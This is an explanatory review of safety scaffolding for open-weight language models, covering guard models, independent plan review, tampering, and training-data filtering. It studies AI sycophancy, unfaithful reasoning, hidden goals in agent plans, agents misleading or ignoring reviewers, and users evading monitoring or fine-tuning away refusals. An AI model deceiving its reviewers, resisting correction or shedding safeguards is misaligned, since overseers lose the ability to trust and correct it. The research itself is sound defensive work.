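# Adding alignment scaffolding to open-weight language models: whether it works, how easily it is removed, and the risks of spreading the tools

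## What alignment scaffolding is and what changes when the weights are public

Alignment scaffolding is code and written instructions that surround a language model and steer or check its behaviour without changing the model itself. A simple example is a filter that screens each request before it reaches the model. Companies that offer language models over the internet run this code on their own servers, where users cannot alter it. Some developers, including some of these companies, also publish models that anyone can download, and whoever runs such a model decides what scaffolding to use, if any. Researchers disagree about how much scaffolding can improve safety in that setting, and about who gains most when the tools become cheap and easy to find.

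### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what text the model produces in response to the text it receives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, orders the levels of access developers give from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models that anyone can download. Downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight. The review, published in February 2026, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

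People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, because most developers publish the weights but not the training code or data. People disagree about what a developer should have to publish to earn the label. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (2024) requires the weights, the code for preparing data and training, all the training data that the developer can legally share, and a detailed description of any data they can't, such as patient records. When volunteers tested models against the definition, EleutherAI's Pythia and AI2's OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks even this definition is too lax. His *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers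 keep data secret makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its original data.

This dispute matters less for scaffolding than one might expect, because a filter only needs a model that runs, and the weights plus some standard software are enough for that. But without the training data, outsiders cannot inspect it to check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous material before training.

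### Safeguards inside the model and code around it

Alignment here means getting a model to do what the people responsible for it intend, without harming its users or anyone else. Developers work towards this partly through training. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, or filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Both methods create built-in safeguards, which are part of the weights and so come with every copy of the model.

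These safeguards can also be removed. Tampering means changing a downloaded model to weaken or remove its built-in safeguards, often by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort this takes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want developers to estimate a model's "safety gap" before they start training it. The safety gap is how much more dangerous capability the model has with its safeguards stripped than with them intact. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

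Scaffolding does not change a model's weights. The introductory site AISafety.info describes it as code built around a language model to augment its capabilities or, more loosely, as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. Most scaffolding has nothing to do with safety. It lets a model search for information, use tools or check its own work, and according to the site, one simple scaffold can cut error rates by half or more in many types of task. Alignment scaffolding is the part that steers or checks the model's behaviour. The line between it and other scaffolding is not sharp, since a loop that makes a model recheck its arithmetic is equally useful for accounting and fraud.

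AISafety.info also notes that the term does not typically cover code that alters a model's internals, such as fine-tuning or activation steering (which changes the numbers passing through the network while it runs). Steering at generation, where external code changes the probabilities of the next words as the model writes, is a borderline case. It reaches further into the model's workings than a filter does, but it counts as scaffolding here because, like a filter and unlike fine-tuning, it leaves the weights on the disk unchanged and the person running the model can delete the code at any time.

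### Five kinds of scaffolding

The person or organisation that runs a model and decides what code surrounds it is the deployer. Five sorts of scaffolding are open to a deployer:

- Standing instructions are text that the deployer puts in front of every conversation, setting out the model's role and limits. They enter the model as ordinary input, so they help only as far as the model follows them.
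- A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or not allowed. The surrounding code then lets the text through, blocks it or passes it to a human.
- A corrector model rewrites another model's answer to make it more helpful, honest or harmless. It works from finished text and needs nothing from the first model's insides, which makes it a natural candidate for reuse across models, if tests bear that out.
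- Steering at generation changes the probabilities of the next words while the model is writing. It therefore acts before a bad answer exists, but the code has to run at every step of the writing.
- Independent review is a fresh call to a language model that judges another call's plan before any software carries the plan out. Deployers can pair it with hard limits on actions, or "sandboxing", which might stop a system from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files.

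| Kind of scaffolding | What it needs access to | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The text that goes into the model | Whoever assembles the model's input |
| Guard model | Requests, answers or both | Whoever runs the code between user and model |
| Corrector model | The finished answer, usually with the request | Whoever runs the code that delivers answers |
| Steering at generation | The next-word probabilities at every step, which a hosted service may not expose | Whoever runs the program that generates the text |
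| Independent review with limits on actions | The plan in readable form, and control over the tools | For the review, whoever runs the surrounding code; for the limits, whoever administers the computer and accounts that the tools act on |

On a company's service, the entries in the right-hand column mostly refer to the company, or to a business customer if that customer added the scaffolding. In an office that runs its own model, they may refer to an administrator and exclude the rest of the staff. On a private laptop, all five entries refer to the same person.

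A deployer can choose between two designs of guard model. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples. They are fast and cheap to run, but they usually have to be retrained when the policy changes, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. The newer design takes the deployer's written policy as input and reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI released an open-weight model of this type in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, where the deployer lacks examples to train one, or where good, explainable labels matter more than speed. This design appeals to small organisations because writing a page of policy is much easier than collecting thousands of labelled messages. Its slower response is part of what people call the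 alignment tax, the money, speed or usefulness given up for a safety measure.

### What a download leaves behind

When a company hosts a model, users can reach it only through that company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this lets the company do: monitor use, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that is downloaded. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, combine it with other models, connect it to tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

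Some of a hosted service's protections are just software, and a deployer can set up equivalents. The deployer can easily write standing instructions, download a guard model, and call the same model a second time to review a plan. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, released with two open-weight models in August 2025, warns that in some contexts developers and businesses will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into the company's hosted products. But a company may keep its own filters private, in which case the deployer has to find and test a substitute.

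Other protections depend on controlling the server:

- Account checks work because a user must come to the company for access. Someone who already has the file needs no account.
- Monitoring requires that requests pass through the company's machines. A model running on a private computer sends its developer nothing.
- A ban cuts off an account, and a downloaded copy has none.
- When a host patches a model, every user gets the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.
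- Withdrawal stops a hosted model for everybody, whereas copies of a published model keep running.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of writing. A model hub (a website, such as Hugging Face, where the public can download models) can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Deleting the hub's copy does not remove copies that people have stored or uploaded elsewhere.

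When someone downloads a model, control over that copy moves from the developer to whoever runs it. A hospital that serves an open-weight model to its staff can check accounts, keep logs and ban people, just as OpenAI can with its own customers. But the developer can no longer enforce these or any other safeguards, so the safety of each copy depends on a deployer the developer may never hear of. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning through a company's own API can override even a hosted model's safeguards.

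Researchers who study open-weight risks agree that scaffolding is weak against such a deployer. Casper and colleagues write that external safety tools are valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for anyone with the model to disable. This is partly why they leave content filters out of their list of 16 open problems. Tse and colleagues also say that scaffolding can be "trivially" disabled, but they argue for supplying it anyway because it helps prevent accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated actors, and gives other developers a starting point for their own safety systems.

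### A clinic and a laptop

Suppose a small clinic wants a model to summarise notes and draft letters to patients. It does not want patient records to leave the building, so it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on site. Local control of sensitive data is one of the standard arguments for open weights. The clinic puts a guard model in front, with a page of written policy. It also limits the tools, so the software can look up the appointment book and save a draft letter but cannot send anything or change a prescription.

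A patient writes in to ask how many of her tablets would do serious harm. The guard model flags the message, and the surrounding code forwards it to a nurse. Later, the model misreads a note and proposes doubling a dose in someone's record. The guard model lets this through because the text looks like ordinary clinical work, but the record doesn't change, since the software has no permission to write to it.

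Meanwhile a stranger downloads the same weights to a laptop. (The model has to be a modest one, since the largest take substantial computing power and expertise to run.) The stranger installs no filter and gives the model free use of a browser and an email account. If the stranger asks the question about the tablets, the only safeguard is the refusal that the developer trained into the weights, and that may be gone too if somebody has already tampered with this copy. The clinic's precautions don't affect the stranger's copy. The developer can publish a safer version for the clinic to install, but can't make the stranger switch to it.

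Arguments about scaffolding for open-weight models often mix up three questions that are separate in this example. The first is whether the scaffolding works on this model. Whoever built the clinic's guard model probably tested it on other kinds of message, perhaps in another language. The clinic needs to know how often it misses a dangerous request and how often it delays a harmless one, because a nurse who gets forty false alarms a day will stop opening them. If the clinic changes to a different model next year, a corrector or steering code that suited the old one may do worse on the new one. Experiments with the scaffolding switched on can answer all of this.

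Whether the scaffolding stays on depends on who controls the machine and what reasons they have to leave the code alone, not on how accurate the scaffolding is. The clinic has to answer to patients and regulators, though its administrator might well switch off the guard model on a busy day when it slows everything down. The stranger has no such reasons to leave a filter on, so even one that never made a mistake would do nothing on the laptop.

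Spreading these tools may help people who misuse them as well as the people they were built for. Suppose someone packages the clinic's whole arrangement and gives it away. Other clinics could set up in an afternoon what they could not have built themselves. The stranger can download the package too, and may use it in ways its author did not intend. Code that rewrites answers to suit one set of aims can rewrite them to suit another, and a guard model that applies any written policy will apply a censor's. So the package could work well and stay switched on in every clinic, and still do some harm elsewhere. How much harm depends on what people like the stranger could already do without it.

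## The view that alignment can be added from outside the model

The clinic and the stranger run the same weights, but only the clinic ends up with a fairly safe system. Some people who work on AI safety base their approach to alignment on that difference. *Userland Alignment*, a 2026 post by Josh H on the forum LessWrong, puts the idea most broadly. It argues that behaviour comes from the model together with its "harness" (another word for scaffolding), the instructions the harness supplies and the environment the system works in. On this view, a model may have good or bad tendencies, but calling the model itself aligned or misaligned is a category error.

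The title borrows from operating systems such as Linux, where "userland" is the software that runs on top of the core, or kernel. Anyone can write a harness, but very few organisations can afford to train weights. The post presents this work as an addition to safety training and says that aligning the model itself may matter more. The hope is that when a dangerous model comes out, most people will use it inside a harness that nudges it towards safe behaviour.

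The post is partly about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over society bit by bit. A well-behaved majority of users would help a lot against that, but much less against harm that one hostile user could cause alone.

### Goals written in plain English

The idea of putting a system's aims in the code around the model predates ChatGPT. Shapiro's *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture* (2021) set out a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. It had built-in guiding principles, which he called Core Objective Functions. In practice, this means giving the system ethical goals in ordinary language alongside its task. For example, a user who asks it to make money might also tell it to make the world a better place and to check before spending more than a set sum.

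Those examples come from Seth Herd, who has developed the idea furthest. Before turning to AI alignment, Herd spent about 23 years studying human thought with neural network models of the brain. He writes about language model agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan a task and carry it out with tools. The best-known early example was AutoGPT, which became popular in spring 2023. Herd pointed out in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) that these programs take their goals and do much of their reasoning in English, so people can read what they are trying to do.

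The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), turned this into an argument about human survival. They compared language agents with reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a mathematical score of their performance. The right score is hard to choose. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. Even with a correct score, a system can learn the wrong goal. Agents trained to open chests with keys when keys were scarce kept pursuing keys even when they had more than they needed.

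A user can give a language agent a goal in ordinary language, such as putting the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and rely on the model's common sense to fill in what the user leaves unsaid. The agent also stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this makes a dangerous plan much easier to detect and stop, perhaps automatically.

To show what that might be worth, they took four probabilities from earlier work by Joseph Carlsmith, all on the assumption that somebody builds AGI:

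- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that set off power-seeking
- 0.4 that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity
- 0.95 that this amounts to an existential catastrophe

Multiplied together, these give about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divided the first and third by ten and halved the second, which gives about 0.05%. In a more cautious version, they halved the first and third and reduced the second by a quarter, which gives 1.9%. The two results differ by a factor of nearly forty only because they assigned different numbers to the words "very substantial" and "moderate". So the calculation illustrates their argument without adding evidence for it. It also leaves out catastrophes that people cause on purpose, which are a large part of the worry about open weights.

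Writing a goal in English does not determine how the system will interpret it. Shapiro proposed three top-level goals: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. Herd rejected them because he expected them to produce a world with no humans and many prosperous AIs that do not suffer. He would put corrigibility first, meaning that the system lets people correct it.

### How independent review works

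An agent can have good goals and still make a plan that violates them. Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, proposed independent review to catch such plans. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent writes a plan.
2. The surrounding code makes fresh calls to a language model, which see the plan and the goals but not the long exchange that produced the plan. One call asks how the plan could fail to achieve the goals. Another asks for its worst possible side effect.
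3. Further calls estimate how likely each failure or side effect is. The code asks the question in several different wordings and averages the ratings.
4. The code compares the results with limits on severity and likelihood. If the plan is within them, the agent goes ahead. If not, the model revises the plan or drops it and writes a new one, this time with the possible failures in front of it, or the code stops and asks a human.

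Suppose the clinic's agent proposes moving forty appointments because a doctor is ill. A fresh call identifies a bad side effect: a patient who is waiting for an urgent result could slip to next month. Three more calls put the chance of this at 4%, 6% and 11%, which averages 7%. The clinic allows at most 5% for anything that might delay urgent care, so the code passes the plan to the receptionist. (All of these figures are invented.)

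Herd compares the reviewer to a new person judging a committee's plan without having sat through its meetings. He favors a fresh call because a model may talk itself into something over a long chain of reasoning. In *System 2 Alignment*, written about a year and a half later, he adds that people asked whether they really want to carry out their own plan usually say yes. Some evidence suggests that language models have a similar weakness. Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025) describe a "self-correction blind spot", in which models struggle to find errors in their own output but catch identical errors in text from elsewhere.

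Anthropic's constitutional AI uses similar questions during training. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the developer then trains the model on the revised answers. Herd's review is applied to plans while the agent is running, so a clinic that cannot afford to train a model can still use it.

### Why it might be cheap, and why it might suit models without safety training

Herd expects developers to adopt the review because its alignment tax is low. Developers who build agents already have a commercial reason to review whether a plan will work, and adding a question about harm takes only a few more model calls. He points to Tree of Thoughts, a method in which GPT-4 produces and evaluates several lines of reasoning. It raised the success rate on the number puzzle Game of 24 from 4% to 74%. This is good evidence that developers will want structured checking, but little evidence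 of how often such checking catches a harmful plan. *System 2 Alignment* adds that the code can save money by keeping long reviews for important decisions.

Review takes more work when the judgement is hard. Checking the clinic's appointment book doesn't require a textbook, but one commenter on Herd's 2023 post argued that common sense is not enough to review something like a reform of government, and that the reviewer would have to read textbooks on psychology and sociology each time. The same commenter expected agents without such checks to outcompete those that had them. Herd accepted nearly all of this, but replied that other realistic routes to AGI have most of the same problems.

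Herd also thought that scaffolding would matter more for models that have had no safety training. Developers often teach models to behave acceptably through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. He expected some people to run open-source models without this training, because it was thought to make models less creative. Such a model proposes harmful things more often, so its deployer needs the other layers more and has more reason to build them. Conversely, he worried that the deployer of a model that seldom causes trouble might feel that no further safeguards are necessary.

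Another reason the approach could work on these models is that the reviewer only has to recognise that a plan is harmful, and the code then blocks it. A model that readily writes a phishing email may still identify one correctly when prompted in a separate call. This is plausible, but Herd's post reports no experiments on these models or any others.

The commenter also objected that keeping a powerful model without safety training is risky, because it might leak and somebody might build a dangerous agent from it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, leaking is no longer a concern, and the choice is whether to run the model with or without scaffolding.

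### What independence is worth

The benefit of the review depends heavily on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 plans, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. A reviewer that misses 10% of the harmful plans lets 20 through, or 0.2% of all plans.

Now suppose the planner and the reviewer are copies of the same model, and in 30% of the harmful cases neither can detect the problem. Those 60 plans all pass. The reviewer misses 10% of the other 140, which adds 14. The total is 74, or 0.74% of all plans, nearly four times as many as before.

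| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Harmful plans that pass, out of 10,000 plans |
|---|---|
| No review | 200 |
| One review, no shared blind spot | 20 |
| One review, blind spot shared in 30% of harmful cases | 74 |
| Two reviews by the same model, with the same 30% blind spot | About 61 |
| One review by a different model, blind spot shared in 10% of harmful cases | 38 |

The second review by the same model achieves very little. It catches most of the 14 plans that the first review missed by chance, but none of the 60 in the blind spot, and more reviews by that model wouldn't catch those either. In this example, the deployer does better with a single review by a reviewer with different weaknesses.

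Herd's proposal already includes part of this remedy. He suggests using several kinds of language model as well as fresh calls, mainly to make collusion harder. People who run open-weight models are well placed to do this, since they can download a planner from one developer and a reviewer from another. But the 10% in the last row is a guess. Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so they may share more blind spots than one would hope. A deployer can measure the overlap by giving both models the same set of harmful plans and counting how many get past both.

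### Where a review can fail

A reviewer sees the reasoning the agent has written down, which may not be how the model arrived at its plan. Herd discusses experiments in which a model gave the same final answer after researchers changed the intermediate steps of its reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss work by Turpin and colleagues, who put hints in their questions and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

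Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply is weak for any agent that reads email or web pages, because strangers write those and can put hints in them. Herd suggests giving the model smaller pieces of a problem, so that less of its reasoning is hidden. In *System 2 Alignment* he also argues that a fresh reviewer can do some good even if the stated reasoning is unreliable. This seems right for some plans. For example, a reviewer can object to a plan to delete the clinic's patient records without knowing where the idea came from.

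But changes in how models are trained have made this problem worse. Herd's 2023 argument relied partly on agents having no further reinforcement learning, so that nothing directly pushed them towards deception. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Herd warns in *System 2 Alignment* that if they do this intensively, the useful thinking may move into the network's hidden states, and the written steps may have almost nothing to do with it. Reviews might still appear to work, but it would be very hard to tell whether they did.

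A related worry is that an advanced model might develop goals of its own and slip them into the plans it writes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent. They add that the model could only pursue a long-term scheme by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. They also propose having a second model, such as GPT-4, grade every plan for danger, and stopping the agent automatically if a plan fails. Their point about memory still has some force, but their claim that the model does not know it is part of an agent is weaker now that developers train models specifically to work as agents.

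A plan can also mislead the reviewer through its wording. Herd's example is a plan that describes itself as very safe and beneficial. He saw no obvious reason for a model to learn to write this way, but thought that outside reviewers (people helped by other software) should look for it. Li-Chen and colleagues describe a weakness that would make misleading a reviewer easier. Models with this weakness, "reasoning theater bias", accept fallacious arguments because they look logical.

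A correct objection helps only if it changes what the agent does. *System 2 Alignment* acknowledges that a thoroughly trained agent might carry on after a message telling it to do something else, and Herd says he has no good solution. The clinic's limits on its tools would still hold if the agent ignored the message.

Deployers are another weak point, because a review that blocks too many plans annoys the people who pay for it. In the invented example with the 30% blind spot, the reviewer catches 126 of the 200 harmful plans. If it also stops 5% of the 9,800 harmless plans, or 490, about four in five of its alarms are false. A busy deployer might relax the limits to avoid most of these false alarms. If the reviewer then missed 30% of the harmful plans outside the blind spot instead of 10%, the number getting through would rise from 74 to 102.

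Herd calls this pressure "a substantial caveat" and says that any realistic approach to AGI will face it. That is a fair defence when comparing approaches, but it does not help a particular deployer resist the pressure.

### What its supporters have said since 2025

Herd has become more specific about the methods but no more certain that they work. In *System 2 Alignment*, he says "I don't know" whether they would work for real AGI. He suspects that they could make an agent reliably pursue the goal its developers gave it, and that even a rushed team might manage this, but he declines to estimate the odds. He also warns that a system might reinterpret its goals, for instance by deciding that "person" covers any thinking being, so he wants the review to check changes in an agent's beliefs and subgoals as well as its actions.

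Looking back on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, he says agents improved more slowly than he expected. Models needed special training before they reasoned well step by step, and the early agents were bad at reading web pages. He still expects agents to be the first really dangerous AGIs, and wishes more people worked on the alignment problems specific to them. In February 2026, he argued in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* that models need better ways of monitoring their own thinking. He cites a recent study as strong evidence that reasoning models do this less, and less well, than humans. He expects such skills to make models more capable too, so developing them could speed up the technology he is worried about.

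On his author page, which lists posts up to September 2026, Herd says people can probably build and align language model agents up to roughly human levels of competence and independence, after which "it gets really dicey". He would combine several methods and make following instructions the agent's central goal. He puts humanity's long-term chances of survival at around 50% and says he would stop AGI development if it were up to him. He works on agents because he doesn't see how to persuade everyone to stop.

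Making an agent follow instructions doesn't determine whose instructions it follows, and Herd acknowledges on the same page that this lets selfish people seize control. He had already conceded in April 2023 that giving agents their goals in natural language does nothing about the "societal alignment problem", in which some people and groups have aims that conflict with everyone else's. He expected open-source agents to make this problem much worse if they became as capable as he predicted, and called for separate plans for dealing with malicious and careless people.

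He already had an example in ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT that somebody had given the goal of destroying humanity. It was not capable enough to get far, but Herd expected every improvement in models and scaffolding to make such agents more capable. The kind of review he proposes would not stop such an agent, because the review checks plans against the goals that the deployer supplies. At the time, he suggested very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption, which is very different from cheap code that deployers add because it is useful.

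Commenters on Herd's proposal for independent review discussed a milder measure, in which companies that host models would look for patterns of use that suggest an agent and block the agent. One commenter pointed out that a user could switch between two companies' services and a copy of Llama 2 on a private computer, so that neither company would see enough of the pattern to recognise it.

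## The view that only safeguards inside the weights protect an open release

Scaffolding that a clinic adds to its own copy of a model has no effect on the copy a stranger runs on a laptop. Some researchers conclude that a developer who publishes weights should rely on protections that are hard to remove from the weights themselves. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) hold a strong form of this view in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They say that safeguards for open-weight models must be tamper-resistant to be effective, and that people can easily remove scaffolds that use safety classifiers.

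Casper and colleagues take a more limited position. Their paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, covers only safeguards with "distinct implications" for open-weight models. A safeguard qualifies if developers can apply it to an open release and users cannot trivially disable it. Output filters don't qualify because users can switch them off, and because companies also use them on closed models, so they aren't distinctive to open ones.

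This test depends on how hard a safeguard is to remove. A safeguard that stopped only half of all dangerous requests but took a month to remove would pass, while a perfect filter that was easy to remove would fail. A safeguard inside the weights can fail too, as ordinary refusal training does, because it is easy to remove.

Casper and colleagues sort the methods that pass into five groups. Only two, choosing the training data and tamper-resistant training, change the weights. The others are testing models under tampering, releasing them in stages and tracing where copies go. They also value external tools, and praise the guard models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published. The claim that *only* built-in safeguards protect anyone therefore goes further than their paper. Still, a hostile user has to do some work to defeat a good built-in safeguard, and researchers have started to measure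 how much.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model picks up facts as it learns to predict text. Training it later to refuse questions leaves most of those facts in the weights, where a tamperer can recover them. If the developer filtered a subject out of the training data, the tamperer has to teach it to the model, which should take more data and computing power than recovering what the model had already learned.

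O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology related to biological weapons. They filtered the data in two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for terms typical of the subject. About 92% of documents pass this search and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and discards those it scores as dangerous.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword search flags, including many harmless ones about biology.

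The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, so any difference in their knowledge should come from the filtering. To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. They cleaned up the set first because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the cleaned-up test, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and common sense.

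The team then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

The part of the experiment that matters more to someone like the clinic's administrator is the retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, which resembles what a business might do with its own documents. The retraining quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. The filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this sort of damage accidental tampering, and a clinic that fine-tuned its model on old letters could cause it without noticing.

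Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise, since a mostly harmless article may contain two dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would have learned with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing.

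Rathi and Radford found that how well a model learns to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data depends on how the filtering was done. After the same refusal training, models trained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

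The two papers differ on how much filtering adds. In Rathi and Radford's tests, undoing the removal of tokens took 13 times as much retraining data as undoing a leading unlearning method, which suppresses knowledge after training. Undoing the filtering of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered documents and found an advantage of more than ten times. The teams used different subjects, comparison methods and measures, so neither figure reliably predicts what filtering would do for another model.

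### Making relearning expensive

Tamper-resistant training tries to make retraining a model on a dangerous subject slow or self-defeating. In AntiDote, a method described by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, a second network learns to generate weight changes that would make the model harmful. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the effect of such changes while trying to preserve its ordinary abilities. Other researchers build "self-destructive" models, which become worse at everything when retrained on harmful data.

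These methods have a poor record under independent testing. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile retraining, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Part of that gap may come from the different units, since one step usually covers several examples (16 in O'Brien's experiment). Methods that resist retraining for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Developers also train their models against a narrow range of simulated attacks, and real tamperers can use others.

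Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper resistance might last longer if developers built it in during pretraining, the main stage of training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medical knowledge. They first filtered out the fifth of the training data with the most medical content. Then, as the model learned from the rest, they used some of the discarded text once every 50 steps to make it worse at predicting such text.

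They measured how many tokens of medical text a tamperer needs before the model predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. Compared with filtering alone, suppression roughly tripled that number in their smallest model and multiplied it by 20 in their largest, which has about a billion parameters. General abilities suffered little, though the largest model lost somewhat more of its ability in biology than with filtering alone.

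The large multiplier applies to a small number. Filtering alone withstood 0.10 million tokens of retraining, and suppression withstood 2.09 million, which is less than 1% of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used. That comparison is rough because the two teams measured recovery differently. Suppression's advantage over token filtering on actual medical questions also disappeared with longer retraining.

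*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) claims to establish fundamental limits on safeguards that work by slowing retraining, and recommends cryptography and changes to model architecture as more promising. Adopting these alternatives would change what it means to publish a model, because a user who needs the developer's permission or special hardware to run it does not have open weights in the usual sense.

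Few developers report doing any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Six mentioned safety-related choices about training data, some in only a few sentences, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may use methods they don't write about, but three of those on the list, Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have published guard models. Judging by what they report, some of the largest publishers of open weights currently put more visible effort into removable safeguards than into durable ones.

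### The contrary result for gpt-oss

The evidence for filtering comes from small research models. OpenAI tried a milder version on gpt-oss, a model in actual use, and it made little difference. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the training data for hazardous biology and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The paper compares gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After the same training to stop them refusing, the two models performed about equally well on biology.

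Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, but it is weak evidence against thorough filtering. Halving the text on a subject still leaves the other half to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it. The comparison also involves two separately developed models that may differ in other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of the data as well as training near-identical models can. It does show that outsiders learn very little from a model card's statement about filtered data unless the developer says how much it removed and tests the result.

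Wallace and colleagues tried to interpret the result more favourably. They reasoned that if halving the data had done little harm to the model's knowledge of biology, a tamperer might not gain much by adding biology text back. This is somewhat reassuring about one route to misuse, but it implies that the model had already learned most of what it could from the text.

The same team also estimated what a tamperer with a computing budget of more than a million dollars could achieve. They reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its other abilities, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. Across OpenAI's own tests, the resulting versions scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the altered model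 did not reach that level.

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that the model was too limited to add much danger, and that other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. This case didn't depend on the model's refusals surviving. But arguments of this kind stop working as models improve. By the time the paper came out, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. A developer that wants to publish a model of that strength needs safeguards that survive, or some other reason to think the release is safe.

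### Facts, attitudes and skills with two uses

Filtering seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues looked at earlier experiments in which other teams filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. Some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. Those teams suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

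O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of propensities, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, because these don't require precise information. A model can insult someone using words it learned from polite documents. The details of a particular laboratory procedure, by contrast, appear in relatively few places and are hard to guess. This explanation fits the results so far, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. Casper and colleagues also cite work in which filtering failed on some narrower scientific topics, so it won't necessarily work on a factual subject.

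Skills with both good and bad uses are harder still to filter out. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help the owner fix them or help an intruder break in, and both need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive computer security.

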